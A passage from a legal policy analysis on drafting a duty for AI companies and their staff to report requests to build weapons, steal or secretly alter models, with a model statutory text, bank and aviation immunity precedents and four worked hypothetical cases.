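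| Compelled speech (US) | Weak if the report is factual and confidential | Weak on the same conditions | Weak for the reports, stronger if the company must also publish its standards |
| Data protection (EU) | Applies to the requester's name, but a legal duty would provide a basis | Applies to the whole conversation | Strong, because the company would process everybody's messages |

The advantage of staff reports depends on leaving the decision to the employee. Suppose a legislature worried that engineers were hiding approaches and ordered companies to search the engineers' private messages for signs of foreign contact. The companies might then become agents of the government, as the railways did when they tested their drivers. If they did, the Fourth Amendment would apply to case 1 as well.

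## Drafting the duty clause by clause

A lawmaker who wanted employees to report approaches, without ordering companies to search for them, would have to write that choice into the law. Small differences in wording could decide whether a company reports ten customers a year or several hundred, and whether a senior official gets to read a report about himself. There are few AI laws to copy, so most of the clauses would have to come from other fields. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that, outside the EU, no provider in the jurisdictions it surveyed has a binding duty in force to report even serious AI incidents.

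| Clause | Mandatory report to government | Company discretion with published rules | Recipients beyond the government | Precedent and its lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | The company and its staff | The company | The company and its staff, including the chief executive | Cricket: a duty can bind the person approached |
| Harms | A list in the statute | A list in the company's rules | Adds secret control of a model | Explosives ingredients: a short list limits the number of reports |
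| Trigger | A request, even if refused | A risk that meets the company's criteria | A request, especially a concealed one | Antiboycott rules: a request alone can be enough |
| Knowledge | "Has reason to suspect" | "Believes" | "Knows", to spare ordinary government business | Bank reports: a vague test can encourage defensive reporting |
| Monitoring | Minimum standards for detection and review | Whatever the company has promised | None, since officials approach people | Child-abuse tipline: companies may report millions of cases without a duty to search |
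| Deadline | Hours or days | Whatever the company has promised | Days, with no power for officials to extend it | Explosives ingredients: 24 hours is possible |
| Contents | The requester's identity and words | Criteria and yearly totals | The same details as a mandate, held outside the executive branch | Antiboycott rules: names let an authority connect reports |
| Recipient | A federal agency | Whomever the company chooses | Congress, a court or an independent auditor | Moran bill: members of both parties can receive reports |
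| Confidentiality | Secrecy until the investigation ends | The company decides whom to tell | Secrecy, with a way round a recipient who does nothing | British tipping-off law: secrecy should start with the internal report |
| Penalties | Fines for silence | Fines for breaking published rules | Fines that do not depend on the Justice Department | Takáts's model: very large fines make reports useless |
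| Review | A fixed term | Yearly figures that might justify a mandate later | A review by a body outside the executive branch | Bill C-34: a review led by a minister leaves the government judging itself |

### Who must report, and about what

An AI law could place the duty on both the company and its engineers, as the clearance rules do. Binding only one of them would leave either an engineer free to tell nobody or her company free to ignore her report.

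The law must also say which companies it covers. California, New York and Illinois base this on the computing power that went into a model. LawAI would keep that test for identifying developers but make them report incidents involving any of their models. Public data do not show whether the internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach passed the threshold, and better algorithms will probably let smaller models overtake today's best ones. Even LawAI's version would leave out a protein-design start-up that has never trained a large model. Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to allow changes to what a threshold measures as well as to its number, so a regulator might later cover some models because of what they can do in biology.

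The clause on harms could use general words, such as "serious harm to the public", or a list. General words would cover methods nobody has thought of yet, but two companies could read them differently. LawAI's triggers for incident reports are mostly observable events. The closest equivalent in an approach is the request itself, so a list of requests is easier to apply than an estimate of casualties. Existing research on AI incidents is only a partial guide to what belongs on the list. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine safety-critical industries, leaves out security incidents in which outsiders compromise a model, and the foreign officer in case 1 is seeking such a compromise.

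### Knowledge, monitoring and deadlines

A person "knows" of an approach only if she realised what the requester wanted. She "has reason to suspect" one if a reasonable person with the same information would have suspected it, whether or not she did. South Korea's 2026 AI guidelines for finance go further, making firms report immediately when an AI incident that could spread through the financial system has occurred or "may occur". Those firms already send incident reports to their supervisor through an established system, but an engineer who has never reported anything would find "may occur" very hard to apply.

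A strict test of knowledge gives a company a reason not to look for approaches. To address the same problem with incidents, LawAI proposes a duty to maintain reasonable detection procedures. For approaches to staff, such a duty could be cheap to meet, since it might require little more than yearly training and a nominated officer whose number everybody has. But a legal duty to search customers' conversations could make the company an agent of the government under the Fourth Amendment. One compromise is to let each company choose its own procedure, require it to file a copy, and penalise it if it doesn't follow that procedure.

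A single deadline forces drafters to trade speed against accuracy. The EU's code of practice avoids this by splitting the report into stages. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company first sends what it knows, adds to it at intervals, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A company reporting an approach could likewise send a name and a short account in the first few days and the results of its own inquiry later.

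The code also asks companies to include in the first report any action they recommend to the authorities. In case 1 the company could ask the FBI not to contact the officer until it had checked whether he had recruited somebody else. But the code's list of what a report should contain doesn't expressly include who wanted the harm done, so a law on approaches would have to add that. Signatories must keep their records for at least five years, and LawAI wants California to make developers preserve evidence for the same period.

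### Choosing a recipient

Rules from Brazil's judiciary and Japan's procurement officials require public bodies to report AI incidents to another part of the same state. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* criticises this arrangement because it produces a record without making anyone accountable to people outside the government. A report about the official in case 3 would have the same defect if it went only to a federal agency.

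A statute could send every report to two recipients, one of them outside the executive branch. The company would then never have to work out whom the requester served, but more people could leak the name of a suspected spy. Alternatively, the statute could send most reports to one recipient and use another when the requester appears to act for the government. This keeps ordinary cases away from politicians but relies on the company's guess about whom the requester serves.

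### Penalties and review

Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (Bill C-34, 2026) includes a due diligence defence, which generally protects a company that took reasonable care. This defence would suit a duty to report approaches, because even a careful company will misjudge some of them. It would suit an individual engineer less well, because an engineer has no compliance department to help prove reasonable care in court.

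British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed Bill C-34 in June but complained that it did not require AI companies to report violent content to the police (Fraser Valley Today, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). In September she asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Criminal penalties would express stronger disapproval than fines, but they would also give a frightened employee more reason to hide a late report.

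Lawmakers also have to decide how much to leave to regulators. LawAI wants California's emergency agency to be able to add new kinds of incident by regulation, because AI changes faster than legislatures act. Geist has the opposite worry. In *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (2026), he describes telling a parliamentary committee on 1 December about the many issues that Bill C-34 leaves to regulation. This worry is stronger in case 3, because an executive branch that could amend the list by itself could remove its own officials' requests from it. A fixed term would instead make the legislature reconsider the whole duty after a few years, when it would have some figures.

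### Immunity for bank reports

A *safe harbour* is a rule that protects those who report from liability for reporting. Without one, a company might have to choose between being fined for not reporting and being sued for doing so. In a 2018 court brief in *AER Advisors v. Fidelity Brokerage Services*, SIFMA, the trade association for financial firms, called these the "rock" and the "hard place" that those firms would face if judges narrowed their immunity.

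Section 5318(g)(3) of title 31 of the US Code gives financial institutions very broad immunity for reporting. An institution that reports a possible crime to a government agency "shall not be liable to any person" under federal law, state law or a contract. The immunity covers both voluntary and compulsory reports. The section doesn't mention good faith (an honest belief in what one reports), and judges have disagreed since the 1990s about whether the immunity depends on it.

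*Stoutt v. Banco Popular de Puerto Rico* (2003) shows how a report can lead to criminal charges against the person reported and a lawsuit against the reporter. In 1995 Palmer Stoutt lost $300,000 in an apparent investment scam. A cheque he had deposited to cover the payment bounced, and his bank told the FBI that it suspected him of fraud. A grand jury indicted him within a month. Prosecutors dropped the charges early the next year, for reasons that remain unclear. Stoutt sued the bank, arguing that it had known he was innocent.

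The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against Stoutt, holding that the bank's immunity did not depend on good faith. The judges noted that Congress had removed a good-faith condition from an earlier draft, and that the provision's author had wanted "the broadest possible exemption from civil liability". The Second Circuit had ruled the same way in 1999, but the Eleventh Circuit had required good faith in 1997.

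The judges found the policy arguments more evenly balanced. A good-faith condition might not discourage many honest reports, and without one a person like Stoutt has no civil remedy even against a malicious accusation. But honesty is a question of state of mind, which a judge can seldom settle without a trial, so an honest bank could spend years in court. The judges also thought that criminal penalties for false statements would deter deliberate lies, and that investigators would filter out most bad reports before anyone suffered, although investigators did not filter out the report about Stoutt.

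In 2019 a family of investors argued before the same court that the broker Fidelity had wrongly reported them for manipulating a share price, and that immunity could not extend to a report of an impossible crime, such as "killing Abraham Lincoln in 2012". The court held that immunity covered even such a report. Pace, Dvoretzky and Bentz argue in *Brief in Opposition*, written for Fidelity, that no court has ever required good faith for a compulsory report on its own, and that the disagreement concerns voluntary or additional disclosures. *SAR filers beware*, a note to banks from the law firm Gunster, offers less assurance. It cites a 2009 ruling in which a Louisiana court denied a bank immunity because the bank had not reported in good faith. The Supreme Court declined to review that ruling in 2012.

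An AI law could build on the difference between compulsory and voluntary reports. It would give full immunity from civil claims for reports it required, but would protect a voluntary warning to another company only if the sender honestly believed it. The stricter rule for warnings makes sense because a rival company has no investigators to check whether a biologist really is a poisoner. The immunity should also cover what the engineer tells her nominated officer, since the First Circuit left open whether the bank rule protects reports inside a company. People in Stoutt's position could be compensated from public funds so that they would not have to sue.

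### Aviation and the European code

American pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can report safety problems to NASA instead of to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could punish them. NASA removes the names and passes on the lessons. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) says there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management. NASA returns the part of the form with the reporter's name, stamped as a receipt, and ordinarily keeps no copy.

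The protection is narrower than its reputation suggests. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule. It waives only the fine or licence suspension, and only if the breach was inadvertent, the pilot has had no violation in the previous five years, and the report went to NASA within ten days. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA gives hijacking, bomb threats and drug running as examples, and it forwards any such report with the names attached.

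Most approaches would fall under that exclusion, because a foreign officer who offers a bribe is committing a crime. NASA also deletes names, which would remove the most valuable part of these reports, the requester's identity. But some features of the programme are worth copying, such as the receipt and a recipient that does not punish anyone. Case 3 would need a recipient more independent than NASA, which is part of the executive branch.

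The EU offers less protection than either system. Companies that sign its code of practice "recognise" that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". That helps a company if an opponent in court presents the report as a confession, but it grants no immunity, and a regulator can still investigate what the report describes. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a note by the law firm act legal, compares the principle to European data breach rules, under which a notification does not automatically lead to a penalty, and adds that it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice. LawAI suggests that the EU could shield reporters from sanctions, as in aviation, or at least announce that it will treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith.

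### Reporting after saying yes

A generous safe harbour would attract people with something to hide. Suppose the engineer in case 1 takes $200,000 from the foreign officer and alters the model. Months later she hears that the FBI has arrested him. She quickly reports his "approach", leaves out the money, and claims the safe harbour. If the statute protected her from all liability connected with the approach, she could keep the payment and avoid prison.

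The investors who sued Fidelity similarly alleged that the broker had broken the law itself and reported them to cover it up. An arbitration panel had already found that Fidelity believed they were manipulating the market, so the allegation was probably false. But the immunity would have defeated their claim even if the allegation had been true.

The simplest precaution is to protect the engineer for reporting but not for any help she gave. Her employer could not sue her for speaking, but prosecutors could still charge her with altering the model. Aviation reporting works roughly this way, since it gives no waiver for deliberate violations. But the Fifth Amendment would then probably protect her if she stayed silent, and the compromised model might go undiscovered.

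The kind of immunity the Supreme Court approved in *Kastigar* is a middle course, because prosecutors could still use evidence that did not come from an engineer's report. They could seal a copy of their file on the day she reported, to prove later what they already had. An engineer whom nobody suspected would still gain a great deal by confessing early, because most of the evidence against her would come from her report. A legislature might accept that in exchange for finding the altered model. It should not extend the same immunity to companies, which have no privilege against self-incrimination.

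### An illustrative text

The following wording is for a hypothetical U.S. federal law that makes reporting mandatory and sends the reports to a recipient outside the executive branch.

> *Illustration: duty to report approaches*
>
> 1. An approach is a request, offer or threat that seeks help from a covered company, or from anyone who works for it, to do any of these things, whether or not anyone agrees:
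>    - (a) make or use a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon;
>    - (b) steal one of the company's AI models, or alter one without the company's permission;
>    - (c) make a model serve a person or group, and hide this from anyone entitled to check the model.
> 2. A covered company is one that has trained an AI model with more than 10^26 operations. It must appoint a nominated officer.
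> 3. Anyone who works for a covered company, receives an approach and knows that it is one must, within 72 hours, tell the nominated officer or, if the requester works for the company, report under section 5 instead.
> 4. The company must report under section 5 within 72 hours after its nominated officer, or an employee who has read a customer's conversation, knows of an approach. If a life is in immediate danger, the limit is 24 hours.
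> 5. Reports go to the FBI. If the requester appears to act for the federal government, they go instead to the chair and senior minority member of each congressional intelligence committee, who may receive classified information for this purpose. If a recipient does not explain within 30 days what it has done, the reporter may report to the other recipient.
> 6. A report must state, as far as the reporter knows, who made the approach, when and in what words, and how anyone replied. It may include a customer's messages only if an employee has read them.
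> 7. This Act does not require anyone to search messages. A company must file with the Government Accountability Office (GAO) its procedure for choosing which customer conversations employees read, and must follow it.
> 8. Nobody may tell a requester about a report until the investigation ends or two years pass, whichever comes first. Anyone may refuse a request, close an account or mention this duty. The GAO must publish one combined total of reports each year.
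> 9. Nobody is liable for making a report, and no employer or public body may penalise anyone for it, unless a criminal court finds that the person knew it was false. Prosecutors may not use an individual's report, or evidence derived from it, to prove that the individual helped a requester. No other law or contract forbids a report.
> 10. A court may fine a company up to $1 million, or an individual up to $10,000, for knowingly breaking this Act. It may not fine anyone for a late report made before investigators contacted them.
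> 11. This Act ends after five years unless Congress renews it. Before then, the GAO must tell Congress how many reports led to an investigation.

### The four cases under this text

| Case | Who must report | What they report | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: foreign officer and engineer | The engineer, then the company | The offer, the officer's words and his contact details | The nominated officer, then the FBI | 72 hours, then another 72 |
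| Case 2: anonymous customer and pathogen | The company, if an employee has read the conversation and knows he wants a weapon | The request, the reply and the account details | The FBI | 72 hours, or 24 if a life is in immediate danger |
| Case 3: official and chief executive | The chief executive, then the company | The official's request and her refusal | The nominated officer, then the committee leaders | 72 hours, then another 72 |
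| Case 4: chief executive and employee | The employee | The chief executive's request | The FBI directly | 72 hours |

The text works best in case 1, provided the officer says openly what he wants. The engineer doesn't need to know that he is a spy, because section 1 depends on what he asks for. If he offers only a well-paid consultancy, she doesn't yet know of an approach and has no duty to report. The two deadlines also add up to six days, which gives him time to approach one of her colleagues. He could also pose as a Pentagon official. Section 5 would then send the report to Congress, and the FBI would hear of him only if someone there passed it on.

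In case 2 the company would often have no duty to report. The customer asked for help with a dangerous pathogen, and unless he mentioned hurting people, the employee who read his question may suspect that he wants a weapon but not know it. A company could also file a procedure under which employees read almost no conversations. Section 7 would then require it to do almost nothing, though the GAO could tell Congress about this.

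Case 3 produces a report that the official's own colleagues do not receive, and what happens next is less certain. The committee leaders can hold hearings but cannot arrest anyone, and one of them may be the official's ally. Section 8 forbids that ally to warn him, but the Constitution protects what members of Congress say in debate, so a speech there revealing the report would go unpunished. The official's lawyers might also argue that nobody outside the president's staff was "entitled to check" a classified model. If the chief executive kept quiet, the Justice Department would normally have to ask the court for the fine, and it might be reluctant to enforce a law that exposes its own side.

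The employee in case 4 clearly has a duty to report and can do so without going through her boss. But the FBI may reply within 30 days that asking for a hidden loyalty breaks no law, and close the file. Because that reply counts as an explanation, section 5 would not let her take the report to the committee leaders, whose committees could have summoned the chief executive to testify. The chief executive could also describe the hidden loyalty as an ordinary security feature, and she would then be unsure whether he meant to conceal it from the board. If he gave the instruction to an AI system instead of a person, no one would have a duty to report it.

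### Changing one clause

| Change to the text | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Knows" becomes "has reason to suspect" | A suspicious consultancy offer counts | Many technical questions count | Ambiguous classified requests count | An odd instruction from the chief executive counts |
| Only the company has a duty | Depends on the engineer telling the nominated officer | No change | Depends on the chief executive telling the nominated officer | Depends on the employee telling the nominated officer |
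| The FBI is the only recipient | No change | No change | The report goes to an agency whose director the president can dismiss | No change |
| Section 1(c) disappears | No change | No change | No report | Probably no report |
| "Whether or not anyone agrees" becomes "if anyone agrees" | No report | No report | No report | No report |
| "Must report" becomes "may report under published rules" | The company and the engineer decide | The company decides | The chief executive decides | The employee decides, with legal protection |

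Changing "knows" to "has reason to suspect" has the largest effect in case 2. Suppose employees read 10,000 conversations about dangerous pathogens in a year, and 100 of them come from people who want a weapon. Only ten of those people say so. Under "knows", the company reports those ten and misses the other 90. Suppose "has reason to suspect" would lead it to report 80 of the 100, along with 5% of the 9,900 innocent conversations. The FBI would receive 575 reports, and about 14% of them would be about people who want a weapon.

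These figures are invented, and one would-be poisoner in every hundred conversations is probably far too many. If the true number were ten in 10,000, the company would report eight would-be poisoners and about 500 innocent people, so fewer than 2% of its reports would identify a real one. The FBI could still read 500 reports from one company. Deciding whether to visit 500 scientists, students and novelists to find eight people is harder, and depends on how much damage each of the eight could do.

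The looser wording has fewer drawbacks for staff, because few people approach them and those who do have usually chosen their target. It would let the engineer report a strange consultancy offer before the person making it asked for anything improper. But section 10 could then expose her to a fine for not reporting an approach that a judge thought should have made her suspicious. A statute could avoid this by using "has reason to suspect" for what staff must tell the nominated officer, and fining individuals only if they actually knew.
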